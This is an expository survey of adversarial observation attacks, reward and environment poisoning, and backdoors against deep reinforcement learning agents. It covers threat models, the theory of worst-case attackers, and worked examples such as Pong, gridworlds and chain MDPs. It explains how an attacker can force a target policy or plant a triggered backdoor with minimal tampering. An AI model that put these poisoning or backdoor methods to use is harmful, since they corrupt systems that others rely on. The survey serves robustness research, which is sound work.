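# Adversarial attacks and data poisoning against deep reinforcement learning agents

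## How a reinforcement learning agent can be attacked, and what an attacker may know

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the agent to collect more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the actions, which lets the agent work from raw input such as camera images. These agents play Atari games and Go at or above human level, control robots, and steer vehicles.

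A change to a neural network's input that is too slight for a person to notice can change its output. Researchers first described this weakness in image classifiers, but deep reinforcement learning agents have it too. An attacker can also exploit things that an agent depends on and a classifier does not have, such as a reward signal, a training simulator and sometimes an opponent. Some attacks target a trained agent while it runs. Others, known as data poisoning, corrupt what the agent learns from. In both cases, the agent under attack is called the victim, and the attacker may be a person or another program.

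### The loop, in a game of Pong

In Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player who misses loses the point. The first to 21 wins. The game's state at any moment is where the ball and paddles are and how they are moving. The agent receives an observation rather than the state itself. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), the observation is the last four screen images, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. A single image would not show which way the ball is going. The agent's neural network turns these 28,224 numbers into an action, such as moving the paddle up or down. The rules of the game, called its dynamics, then produce the next state and a reward, which is +1 for a point won, −1 for a point lost and 0 otherwise.

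A policy assigns each action a probability, given the observation. The return is the total reward over an episode, here one game, so it lies between −21 and +21. The natural return is the agent's return when nobody interferes. Training algorithms usually maximise a discounted version, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1, so early points count for more than late ones.

The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s onward if it follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the same quantity if the agent first takes action a. When the ball is about to pass below the paddle, Q is high for "down" and low for "up". Both functions satisfy the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Attackers can use the gap between the best and worst Q-values to judge how much return the agent would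 lose by making a wrong move at that moment.

Three training methods recur in the literature. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates Q for every action and takes the action with the highest estimate. It learns from past transitions stored in a replay buffer. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the action probabilities directly and limits how much each update can change them. Offline learning trains on a fixed dataset of recorded games instead of live play.

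### Where an attacker can intervene

Every link in this loop is a possible point of attack.

| Point of intervention | What the attacker does to the Pong agent | When |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Alters pixels on their way to the network; the real ball stays where it is | During or after training |
| Action | Turns "up" into "down" after the network has chosen | During or after training |
| Reward | Reports +1 for a lost point | During training |
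| Dynamics | Changes how the ball bounces or how the paddle responds | During or after training |
| Dataset | Edits the stored games from which the agent learns | During training |
| Weights | Edits the file that holds the network | Usually after training |
| Opponent's moves | Plays the other paddle so as to make this agent fail | Usually after training |

Attacks on observations do harm only by changing the agent's actions, while attacks on dynamics change the environment directly. When an attacker adds a perturbation δ to an observation o, the network computes its action from o + δ, but the game continues from the true state under its usual rules. If the action is unchanged, the attack has no effect at that step. Changing how the ball bounces alters its path whatever the agent does, and every later state follows from that change. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) organize their survey,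 *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, around this division. They count tampering with actions as an attack on the dynamics, since the agent cannot distinguish a reversed "up" from a paddle that responds wrongly. They leave out attacks on rewards because a trained agent no longer uses them.

*Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Peng and colleagues, 2019) suggests ways an attacker might reach these points outside a laboratory. The attacker could plant malware in the software that processes camera images, or interfere with the wireless signals that carry commands to a robot's motors. The dynamics could change through a different road surface under a self-driving car, or a shift in a robot's weight. The paper offers these as scenarios, and most experiments in the field simply give the attacker access.

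An attacker's point of access during training determines what they can see and change. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who releases a doctored simulator. Common robotics simulators take in actions and return states, while the user's own code computes the rewards, so the developer can change dynamics and observations but cannot see or alter the rewards. The developer also works in the "inner loop", because the simulator must make each change during play, before anyone knows how the episode will turn out. An "outer-loop" attacker edits the replay buffer afterwards and can see whole episodes. This makes the attack easier, but the access is harder to get because it often requires malware that can reach the training machine's memory. Both attackers typically aim to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the agent observes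 a chosen pattern.

Attacks on the weights bypass the learning process. Besides state perturbations, *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists attacks that manipulate the network's parameters directly, and *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) allows for backdoors that an attacker plants after training. The attack in the last row of the table requires the least intrusion. The attacker trains an opponent, called an adversarial policy, to beat one particular victim. The opponent makes only legal moves and never tampers with the victim's inputs.

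### Knowledge, reach and expense

Researchers use two labels, "white-box" and "black-box", to describe three properties of an attacker that vary independently: what the attacker knows, what the attacker can change, and how much interaction or computing the attacker can use.

Xiao and colleagues compare twelve attacks in a table, with separate columns for knowledge of the victim's architecture, knowledge of its weights, the ability to query it, and whether the attack runs in real time. One attack uses full knowledge of the weights but is too slow to use during play, because it solves a long optimisation problem for every frame. Another runs in real time without using the victim's weights or querying it. It computes a perturbation in one quick step on a different network and applies that to the victim.

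Attacks can also require many queries. The simplest way to estimate a gradient (the direction in which to push each input number) without the weights is to nudge each number up and down and watch the output. This takes 2n queries for n numbers, or 56,448 queries for a single decision by the Pong agent. Xiao and colleagues reduced the number by sampling pixels and concentrating on regions where the gradient is large, but the attack was still too slow when repeated at every frame. Schott and colleagues estimate that typical query-based attacks need hundreds to thousands of queries per perturbation. By comparison, the fast gradient sign method, the standard attack when the weights are known, needs one forward and one backward pass through the network.

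An attacker can also do much of the computation in advance by training a learned adversary, a second network trained by reinforcement learning to choose damaging perturbations. (Schott and colleagues call it an adversarial policy, a name that other authors reserve for opponents in a shared game.) Training may require a great deal of play against the victim, but each perturbation then takes only one forward pass.

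An attacker may be able to change only part of the agent's input. Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019), in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, let the attacker alter only the newest image, because the older ones are already in the agent's memory. In Pong, this limits the attacker to a quarter of the input at any one step.

### From the weights down to nothing

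With reach and expense set aside, the levels of knowledge run roughly as follows.

1. The victim's weights. The attacker can compute exactly how each pixel affects the chosen action. This is white-box access.
2. Queries to the network. The attacker cannot see the weights but can run the network on inputs of their choosing. The output may be a full set of action probabilities or only the action itself, which is less informative. The term "gray-box" is useful for keeping this level apart from the ones below it, though Xiao and colleagues and Schott and colleagues both class it as black-box.
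3. The training environment. The attacker has the same game and trains a Pong player of their own, a surrogate policy. They compute attacks on the surrogate and rely on transfer, the tendency of a perturbation that fools one network to fool another. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who trains a DQN agent to stand in for an unknown PPO agent.
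4. Observation–action pairs. The attacker has recordings of play and trains a network to predict what the victim will do. Zhao and colleagues work at this level: their attacker watches the agent, with no access to the training environment and no queries.
5. Observations only. Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, picture a vehicle that sends its camera images to a server over one channel and receives commands over another, so that an eavesdropper may catch the first and miss the second. Such an attacker can still train a network to predict the next image. Since the paddle's movement between two images gives away the action, the network picks up something of the policy.
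6. Nothing readable. The attacker can add numbers to the observations but cannot see them. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to spoofing a GPS signal. Their attacker still knows how many agents there are, how many numbers each one receives and the range those numbers can take.

Black-box access, in the broad sense, covers every level from 2 down, because the attacker has neither the weights nor the gradients. Papers differ on whether the attacker may query the network.

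Andam and colleagues argue for this kind of ordering on the grounds that attacks needing less information are more plausible, since they apply to more systems. But an attacker with the access described at one level does not necessarily have everything listed below it. Someone may steal a network's weights, for example, without having a copy of the simulator. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who fits partly into two levels. The attacker makes no queries, and its only information specific to the victim is 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour, about 6,000 time steps. But it also needs a matching task environment, with its rewards, to train a surrogate, so "demonstrations only" accurately describes its information about the victim but omits the simulator.

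Papers use the same label, "white-box" or "black-box", for very different attackers. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) bases the distinction on what the attacker knows about the environment, not about the victim's network. Its white-box attacker knows the environment's parameters, while its black-box attacker has to estimate them from data.

| Work | What its "black-box" attacker has |
|---|---|
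| Huang and colleagues, first variant | Training environment, learning algorithm and its settings, network architecture; only the weights are missing |
| Huang and colleagues, second variant | Training environment, without the algorithm or its settings |
| Schott and colleagues | For many of the attacks, the victim's output on chosen inputs |
| *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* | Free interaction with the unattacked environment |
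| Fan and colleagues | Recorded episodes and a matching task environment |
| Zhao and colleagues | Recorded observations and actions |
| Andam and colleagues | Observations alone, or nothing readable |
| *When Can You Poison Rewards?* | Data from which to estimate the environment |

"Gray-box" is also used inconsistently. The survey *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) uses it for an attacker who may see states and rewards but lacks details of the learning algorithm. Zhao and colleagues use it for an attacker who has partial information about the agent or its training environment and retrains a copy, which is close to what Huang and colleagues had called black-box. A success rate against a "black-box agent" therefore means little without knowing which of these attackers achieved it.

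### How large a change

Most work on observation attacks gives the attacker a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which is the largest change allowed. A norm measures the size of the change, and three norms are common. Suppose the observation is (0.50, 0.20, 0.90) and the attacker adds (0.03, −0.04, 0).

- The l-infinity norm is the largest single change, ignoring its sign: 0.04.
- The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.
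- The l1 norm is the sum of the changes, again ignoring signs: 0.07.

The best kind of attack depends on the norm used to limit the perturbation. Under an l-infinity budget, the attacker does best to change every number a little, while under an l1 budget it can be better to change a few numbers a lot. To make the norms comparable, Huang and colleagues set each budget to the size, in that norm, of a perturbation that changes all d numbers by ε. This gives ε√d for l2 and εd for l1. For the Pong agent, with ε at 0.001, the l1 budget is about 28, which is enough to switch 28 pixels from black to white. In one Pong example, the best l1 perturbation drew a fake ball below the real one, and the agent lost the point.

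The l-infinity version at the same ε is too small even to be stored in an ordinary 8-bit image. Such an image records brightness in steps of 1/255, about 0.004, and rounding removes a change of 0.001. The attacker has to make the change after the computer has converted the image into the network's input numbers. A small budget can therefore hide a large assumption about which part of the system the attacker can access.

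Budgets are also hard to compare across tasks. Fan and colleagues apply theirs to raw sensor values, and use 0.05 to 0.20 for most of their simulated robots but 0.003 to 0.007 for a driving simulator. Budgets for attacks on the environment's dynamics are even harder to compare. Ideally, they would limit how far the attack moves the next state, but most simulators cannot replay a step to show what would have happened without the attack. Schott and colleagues note that researchers often limit the size of the attacker's action instead, so an ε for a push on a ball and an ε for a change in its position measure different things.

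### Lowering the return, or choosing the behaviour

In an untargeted attack, the attacker looks for perturbations that minimise the victim's expected return. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the victim behave in a chosen way or reach a chosen state. To do this, the attacker can define their own reward, such as +1 for every step the paddle spends at the top of the screen, and look for perturbations that maximise it.

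Many attacks try to lower the agent's return only indirectly, by altering the image so that the network's action probabilities differ as much as possible from those on the original. This takes less computation than planning over a whole game, but a high rate of changed actions does not necessarily mean a large loss of points. In Pong, for example, a wrong move while the ball is at the far end loses no points.

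Return can be the wrong measure for targeted attacks. A backdoor is supposed to leave the return unchanged until the trigger appears, so Rathbun and colleagues set two objectives. The agent should follow the attacker's chosen action as closely as possible when the trigger is present, and perform as much like a clean agent as possible when it is absent. The first objective corresponds to the attack success rate, the share of occasions on which the chosen behaviour occurs.

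Fan and colleagues face a related problem with attacks on safety, where the attacker wants a robot to break its safety limits and may not care whether it completes the task. Their main measure adds up violations over an episode. Ending the episode early leaves fewer steps for violations, so an attack that does this can score lower than a milder one that lets the robot keep going. They therefore also report the violation rate per step and how often episodes end early.

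## Theory: the worst that false observations can do

An attacker who can change only what an agent observes can influence what happens only through the agent's own actions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) modelled this situation mathematically in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, and much of the later theory builds on their model. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard description of an agent in an environment. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a, s′), a discount factor γ, and the probability p(s′|s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action.

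The state-adversarial Markov decision process extends the ordinary one with a set B(s) of permitted false reports for each state s. At every step the attacker sees the true state s and picks a state s̃ from B(s). The agent chooses its action based on s̃, but the next state depends on that action and the true state s. For a car that navigates by GPS, B(s) might contain every position within two metres of the real one. The car steers by the reported position but moves from its real one. Under a perturbation budget ε, B(s) contains every observation within ε of the true one.

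Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker's choice depends only on the current state. They also consider agents with stationary policies, which have no memory and always respond to the same observation with the same action probabilities.

### The worst attacker against a fixed agent

Suppose the agent's policy π is fixed. Let V(s) be a guess at the return the agent can expect from state s when the attacker does its worst. The following rule, a Bellman operator, improves the guess:

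(LV)(s) = min over s̃ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|s̃) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The false state s̃ appears only in the policy, while the transition probabilities and the reward use the true state s. For each permitted report, the rule finds which actions the agent would take and computes their result from the true state, then keeps the lowest result. Zhang and colleagues prove that applying the rule once to every state multiplies the largest error in V by at most γ, so repeating it converges to the exact worst-case value from any starting guess. When γ is 0.9, 44 rounds reduce the error to less than 1% of its initial size.

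The attacker's problem is a Markov decision process with the same states as the agent's. The attacker's action is to choose a false report, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. A large penalty rules out reports outside B(s). The agent is part of the attacker's environment because it turns reports into actions with fixed probabilities. Standard results then guarantee that a worst attacker exists and that it needs neither randomness nor memory.

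This reduction also determines what the attacker must know. To compute the worst attack exactly, the attacker needs the agent's action probabilities and the environment's rules. An attacker without these can learn the attack by trial and error if it can run the agent in its environment, feed it false observations, and see the true states and rewards. It doesn't need the agent's weights or gradients. Attackers trained this way have driven simulated robots to negative returns.

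Because the rule includes the term γV(s′), the worst attack has to be planned over several steps. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) give the example of an attacker who only prevents the best immediate action, and so misses the chance to lead the agent step by step into a trap. They prove that several common attacks, which treat each step separately, can fall short of the worst case for this kind of reason.

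### A three-state example

Zhang and colleagues work through an environment small enough to solve by hand, with three states (S1, S2 and S3) and two actions (A1 and A2). A1 keeps the agent in its current state and gives a reward of 1 in S2 and S3 but 0 in S1. A2 moves the agent from S1 to S2, from S2 to S3, or from S3 to S1, and gives a reward of 1 only when the agent leaves S1. (The transition list in the paper's appendix conflicts with the paper's results; the rules given here reproduce those results.) The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The attacker may report any state to the agent as any other.

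Without an attacker, the best policy plays A2 in S1 and A1 in S2 and S3, and it earns a reward of 1 at every step from any starting state. Under attack, the same policy earns nothing. When the agent is in S1, the attacker reports S2, so the agent plays A1 and stays in S1 for no reward. When the agent is in S2 or S3, the attacker reports S1, so the agent plays A2 and leaves a state where staying would have earned a reward of 1.

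An agent that tosses a coin does better. It ignores the reports, so the attacker can't influence its actions, and it earns 1 on half its steps. The table gives the returns from each starting state under the worst attack. The rows for probabilities 0.9 and 0.99 cover two more policies that ignore reports, under the same rules.

| Policy | From S1 | From S2 | From S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 on seeing S1, A1 otherwise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
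| Always A2 | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| A1 or A2 with equal probability | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A1 with probability 0.9 | 61 | 66 | 63 |
| A1 with probability 0.99 | 43 | 85 | 71 |
| Always A1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Of the eight deterministic policies, six use both actions, and the attacker can keep the return of all six at zero by always inducing the wrong action. The other two are "always A1" and "always A2". None of the eight does at least as well as the coin-flip policy from every state. By contrast, an ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic policy that matches or beats a random one.

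### No policy is best from every start

In the last rows of the table, the agent earns more from S2 the more often it plays A1, but beyond some point its return from S1 falls. Zhang and colleagues prove that no stationary policy here is best from every starting state. Such a policy would have to match "always A1" by earning 100 from S2 and S3, so it would have to play A1 with certainty in those states whatever the attacker reports. The attacker can report S1 there, so the agent must also play A1 when it sees S1. That makes it the "always A1" policy, which earns nothing from S1, while choosing actions by coin flip earns 50 from there.

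In *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, Han, Su and colleagues (2022) study teams of agents, each with its own attacker, and find that a policy that is best from every state need not exist there either. They therefore use a weaker criterion, which weights each state's worst-case value by the probability of starting in that state and adds up the results. They prove that some policy maximises this total whenever the states and actions are finite in number. In the three-state example, "always A1" has the highest average in the table, 66.7, when each start is equally likely, but it is worthless if the agent always starts in S1.

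An agent with memory can improve on these figures if it knows where it starts. From S1, it can play A2 once and then A1 forever, ignoring every report, and collect the full 100. From S2 or S3, it gets the same return by always playing A1. No single policy can do both, because the first action has to differ and the attacker can send the same first report in either case.

Zhang and colleagues left open whether policies with memory could restore a single best policy. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) returned to the three-state example in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* and proved that they cannot. But a best policy with memory does exist once the probabilities of the starting states are fixed. Together with a suitable attacker, it forms a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its strategy alone.

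### A brittle network or a fragile policy

The three-state agent has no neural network. Its failure comes from the policy itself, unlike the weakness researchers first found in image classifiers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) draw this distinction in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* with a gridworld, a small map of square cells. The gridworld agent earns +1 for reaching a target, which ends the game, and −1 whenever it enters a trap. It stores its policy in a table with one exact entry per cell, so there is no approximation error. Without an attacker, it walks straight to the target.

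The attacker can shift the agent's reported position by one cell up, down, left or right. The table gives the right action for every cell, but the shift makes the agent look up the wrong one. This is enough to make the agent enter a trap repeatedly without ever reaching the target, so its undiscounted losses grow without limit.

In Pong, by contrast, a tiny pixel perturbation leaves the ball's position clearly visible, and a perfect player would make the same move. The network fails because it extracts the wrong features. A better network could in principle fix this, whereas the gridworld agent needs a policy that accounts for false observations.

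Researchers disagree about how much the second fault matters outside toy problems. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, assume that no permitted perturbation changes which action is truly best. They prove that the ordinary optimal policy is then also optimal under attack, from every state, so an agent can be robust without losing any natural return. They support the assumption with tests of standard gradient attacks, and argue that exceptions make up only a small part of the state space when the permitted perturbations are small and the environment is complex.

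But even a small region can matter a great deal, because the exceptions lie near boundaries where the best action changes, such as the point where a car must begin to brake, and an attacker can choose to attack only at those moments. The assumption fails outright in the gridworld, where a one-cell error can change the right move. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) make the corresponding point about learning in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*: an agent with exactly correct values for every true state can still be exploited if it trusts the state it is shown.

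Where the assumption does hold, Li and colleagues explain precisely why trained agents still fail under attack. Ordinary training keeps the average error of the Q-values small. They construct an environment in which this average can be arbitrarily small, yet almost every state has a point within the attacker's budget where the network prefers a wrong action. These points are so rare that the agent hardly ever meets one by chance, so its natural return is excellent, but an attacker who searches for them can find one near almost every state. If the largest error is also small enough, the vulnerable states in that environment shrink to a narrow band around the boundary between actions. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to methods such as PPO that learn action probabilities directly.

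### How memory limits the attacker

Suppose an agent moves along a corridor of numbered cells, and an attacker can misreport its position by at most one cell. If the agent sees "5", it must be in cell 4, 5 or 6. It then moves two cells to the right, which puts it in 6, 7 or 8. If the next report is "9", the true cell is 8, 9 or 10. Only 8 is in both ranges, so the agent knows exactly where it is. To keep the agent uncertain, the attacker has to send false reports that are consistent with one another and with the agent's moves.

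*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) builds an agent on this principle. After each action, the agent lists every state it could have reached from the states it previously thought possible, and keeps those consistent with the new report. It then takes the action whose lowest Q-value across the remaining states is highest. An agent without memory would have to consider every state near the report, including many that its past actions rule out.

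In its original form, this method uses worst-case reasoning both when the agent learns its Q-values and when it chooses actions. To find out which use protects the agent, Venkatesh and colleagues varied them separately in two versions of a gridworld and in CartPole, a pole-balancing task. Most of the protection came from applying the worst-case rule during play. Training under attack with ordinary Q-learning updates, and then acting without the rule, gave about the same result as no defence. The rule adds computation, because the agent must search its list of possible states before every move. In the simpler gridworld, it also made the agent too cautious when no attacker was present, because the list rarely shrank to a single state.

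Memory helps most when the agent knows the attacker's strategy in advance. Zhang and colleagues (2021) proved that a fixed attacker turns the agent's task into a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent receives unreliable observations of a hidden state. When they ran a standard solver for such problems on the attacked gridworld, it produced a controller with only eight memory states that collected close to the full reward.

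That result holds for one attacker that did not respond to the new controller. A real attacker could study the controller and devise a new attack. Kaplowitz and colleagues therefore let both sides use the full history, and expect the attacker's reports to change as well. An attacker facing an agent with memory may do better to use some of its false reports to make the agent less certain of where it has been, even in states where a wrong action does little harm.

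### Finding an attack is easier than finding a defence

McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, compare the computational problems facing the attacker and the defender. They extend the attacker's decision process to cover any combination of attacks on states, observations, actions and rewards. For a fixed victim, the attacker can compute the best attack in time polynomial in the size of the environment and the victim's policy. This also holds for victims with limited memory, but the policy's size then counts every history it can distinguish, and that number rises steeply with the length of the memory.

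Finding the best defence is NP-hard when the attacker can falsify observations, so no efficient algorithm solves every case unless P = NP. The problem remains NP-hard even if an approximate answer is enough, and even if neither side uses memory. An efficient algorithm does exist if the agent always sees the true state and the attacker, who may tamper with actions or with the state itself, wants only to lower the agent's return.

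The example is a ten-by-ten grid with patches of lava. The agent has 20 moves to cross from one corner to the other. It receives −20 each time it enters lava and +1 for every step that ends on the goal. The best route takes 18 moves and gives a return of 3. The attacker can act only in two unmonitored corners of the map, and the best route passes through one of them. The attacker lowers the agent's return to −100 with false observations, equivalent to five steps into lava, and to −160 by controlling the agent's actions. The defence algorithm finds a different route, between the two corners, that still gives a return of 3 under the strongest attack. However, the defender knew where the attacker could act, and the grid happened to have a route that avoided those areas without reducing the return.

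### A bound on the loss

Although no policy need be best, Zhang and colleagues can limit how much a given one loses. They compare the agent's action probabilities on the true state with those on a permitted false one. Their measure is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the Pong agent plays "up" with probability 0.70 and "down" with 0.30 on the real image, and with 0.65 and 0.35 on the altered one, the distance is 0.05. Let D be the largest such distance over all states and all permitted reports. Then, from any starting state:

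loss of value under the worst attack ≤ α × D, where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (largest absolute reward)

The proof treats the attacked agent as an unattacked one with a slightly different policy and applies a known limit on how far apart the returns of two similar policies can be. In the extreme case of the coin-tossing agent, the action probabilities never change, so D is zero and the attack does not reduce the agent's return.

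For most agents the constant is too large for the bound to be informative. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, γ/(1 − γ)² is 0.9/0.01 = 90, so α is 2 × 91 = 182. The return is at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the agent cannot lose more than 10. The bound is therefore uninformative once D exceeds 10/182, or about 0.055. At the distance of 0.05 in the Pong example, the bound on the loss is 9.1, close to the maximum of 10. With γ = 0.99, the constant rises to 19,802 and the cut-off falls to about 0.005.

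D is also a maximum over all states, so one sensitive state can make the bound loose even if the agent never visits it. For a DQN agent that always takes its top-rated action, the distance between its action probabilities for any two observations is either 0 or 1, so the bound is vacuous if the attacker can change the action in even one state. In practice, the bound has been used to guide training, since it gives a reason to penalise large changes in the action probabilities.

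The exact methods do not scale to the agents that people train in practice. The worst-case rule visits every state and every permitted report, and a single observation for the Pong agent contains 28,224 numbers. An attacker who learns by trial and error must choose that many numbers at each step, which Sun and colleagues describe as computationally intractable when observations are images. Their attacker first chooses a change to the action probabilities, of which an Atari game has at most 18, and then uses the victim's weights to find an image that produces that change. This makes the search manageable but requires white-box access. The solver for agents with memory handles only small problems. Kaplowitz and colleagues published the first algorithm for approximate equilibria when both sides use their history, and applied it to problems up to the Atari game Freeway, looking 12 steps ahead.

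For a large network, then, researchers usually have to estimate the worst-case return from known attacks. The worst case is at least as bad as the result of any of these attacks, but a failed search doesn't rule out a worse one that a better attacker might find.

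## Theory: what corrupted rewards and environments can force an agent to learn

Data poisoning changes an agent's policy, so the agent misbehaves on unaltered observations even after the attack ends, whereas falsifying a trained agent's observations works only while the attacker keeps doing it. In most of the theory, the attacker starts with a target policy, which specifies an action for each state, and tries to make the agent learn it with as little tampering as possible. Backdoors need a separate analysis.

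### The cheapest way to make a worse action look best

Suppose an environment has one state and two actions. Action A gives a reward of 1.0, B gives 0.6, and the attacker wants the agent to learn B. A tie would leave the choice to chance, so the attacker wants B's reward to exceed A's by 0.1. The attacker must therefore change the difference between the two rewards by 0.5.

Training lasts 10,000 rounds, and the agent tries A in only 100 of them because B soon looks better. Lowering A's reward by 0.5 each time changes the rewards by a total of 100 × 0.5 = 50. Raising B's reward by 0.5 in the other 9,900 rounds changes them by a total of 4,950. The attacker could also lower A's reward and raise B's by 0.25 each. The total change is then 2,500, but the largest change to any single reward is halved, which helps the attacker if someone is checking for unusual rewards.

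With more than one state, the problem becomes:

minimise the size of R̂ − R, subject to Q̂(s, target action) ≥ Q̂(s, a) + m for every state s and every other action a

R is the true reward function, R̂ the poisoned one, Q̂ the action values under the poisoned rewards, and m the margin. Because Q̂ includes future rewards, changing a reward in one state also changes the value of actions that lead to that state.

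### Poisoning a fixed dataset

*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) solved this problem for agents that learn from stored data. The victim estimates transition probabilities by counting and rewards by averaging, then computes the best policy for that model. The attacker can read the dataset, knows how the victim builds its model, and edits only the rewards. The constraints are linear in the rewards, so a standard solver finds the smallest sufficient change.

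If the victim stores a separate value for each state and action, there are always rewards that will teach it the target actions. The attacker can choose any table of Q-values in which the target action has the highest value in each state, then use the Bellman equation to calculate the rewards that produce it. For example, let every target action have a Q-value of 1 and every other action 0, with γ = 0.9. Every next state is then worth 1, so the reward must be 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for target actions and 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 for the rest. These rewards may differ from the original ones far more than necessary.

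Ma and colleagues use a two-state example to illustrate the smallest change to the rewards that achieves an attacker's goal. The agent receives 1 for staying where it is and 0 for moving to the other state, and the dataset contains one record of each action in each state. To make the agent move every time, with a margin of 1, the attacker swaps the rewards, which changes each by 1. Subtracting 1 from all four rewards would be an equally large change, but staying would remain the best policy, so the size of a change does not by itself determine how much harm it does.

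They also bound the sum of the absolute changes. Let G be the largest amount, over all states, by which the target action falls short of the best alternative, plus the margin. If the dataset has N records in total and at least n for each state and action, the sum lies between ½(1 − γ)Gn and ½(1 + γ)GN. In the two-state example, G is 2, the bounds are 0.1 and 7.6, and the actual sum is 4. The range is wide, but an attacker can compute it from the clean data before deciding whether to attack.

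In a larger example, the victim learned from 400 records to steer a simulated vehicle. Small edits to the rewards made it stop near a destination the attacker chose. The edits had an l2 norm of 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards. However, the victim was a linear controller, so the attacker could only target policies that would be optimal for such a controller under some set of rewards of the permitted form.

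### Poisoning an agent as it learns

*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker who can change either the rewards or the transition probabilities. The attacker knows the true environment but not the agent's learning algorithm. The attacker must make the target policy better than every alternative, and even an environment with ten states and two actions in each has 1,023 alternatives. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker needs to check only the policies that differ from the target in a single state, of which there are ten in this example. The proof assumes that every policy keeps visiting every state.

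Poisoning the rewards is always possible in this setting. Poisoning the transitions is harder, because the attacker can make an action less attractive only by making it lead to worse states more often. The example with actions A and B has no other state to send the agent to, so this attack cannot work there. An extended version of the work, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), reports that in a chain of four states, changing transitions alone could give the target policy a margin of at most 0.75. Changing rewards and transitions together could require much smaller changes than changing either alone, but the best combination took longer to compute. With 100 states, it took 273 seconds, compared with 0.61 seconds for rewards alone.

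An attacker's changes add up over time when the agent learns by interaction. The attacker supplies rewards and next states from a poisoned environment in which the target policy is best. The attack relies on the agent having low regret, which means that the gap between the best policy's total reward and the agent's own grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Because the target policy is best in the poisoned environment, such an agent departs from it in a shrinking share of rounds.

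The attacker can then avoid most of the tampering by leaving the target actions alone and making the others worse, for example by lowering A instead of raising B. In simulations by Rakhsha and colleagues, an attack without this restriction needed smaller changes to the environment, but its total tampering kept rising in proportion to time because it had to tamper even when the agent chose the target actions. The restricted attack required much less tampering overall. The average amount per round kept falling against a learner with a regret guarantee, but levelled off against a Q-learning agent that never stopped choosing some actions at random.

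### When the changes are too small to work

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker that can change each reward by at most Δ. The victim uses Q-learning, which updates one entry in a table of Q-values after every action. Adding Δ to every reward would raise each Q-value by Δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = Δ/(1 − γ), and no attack can raise or lower a Q-value by more than this in the long run. The attacker therefore can't reverse the order of two actions if their Q-values differ by more than 2Δ/(1 − γ).

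The main example is a chain of five states with the goal at the right end. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The attacker wants the agent to walk into the wall at the left end.

| Threshold for Δ | How to calculate it | Value in the chain | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ₁ | (1 − γ)/2 × the smallest lead of a best action over the runner-up | 0.0069 | Below this, the agent eventually learns its true best policy |
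| Δ₂ | (1 − γ)/2 × the largest lead of a best action over the target action | 0.0069 | Below this, the attacker cannot maintain the target policy |
| Δ₃ | (1 + γ)/2 × the largest lead of any other action over the target action | 0.132 | Above this, a fixed attack works |
| Δ₄ | Found by simulation | 1 | Above this, a fast adaptive attack works |

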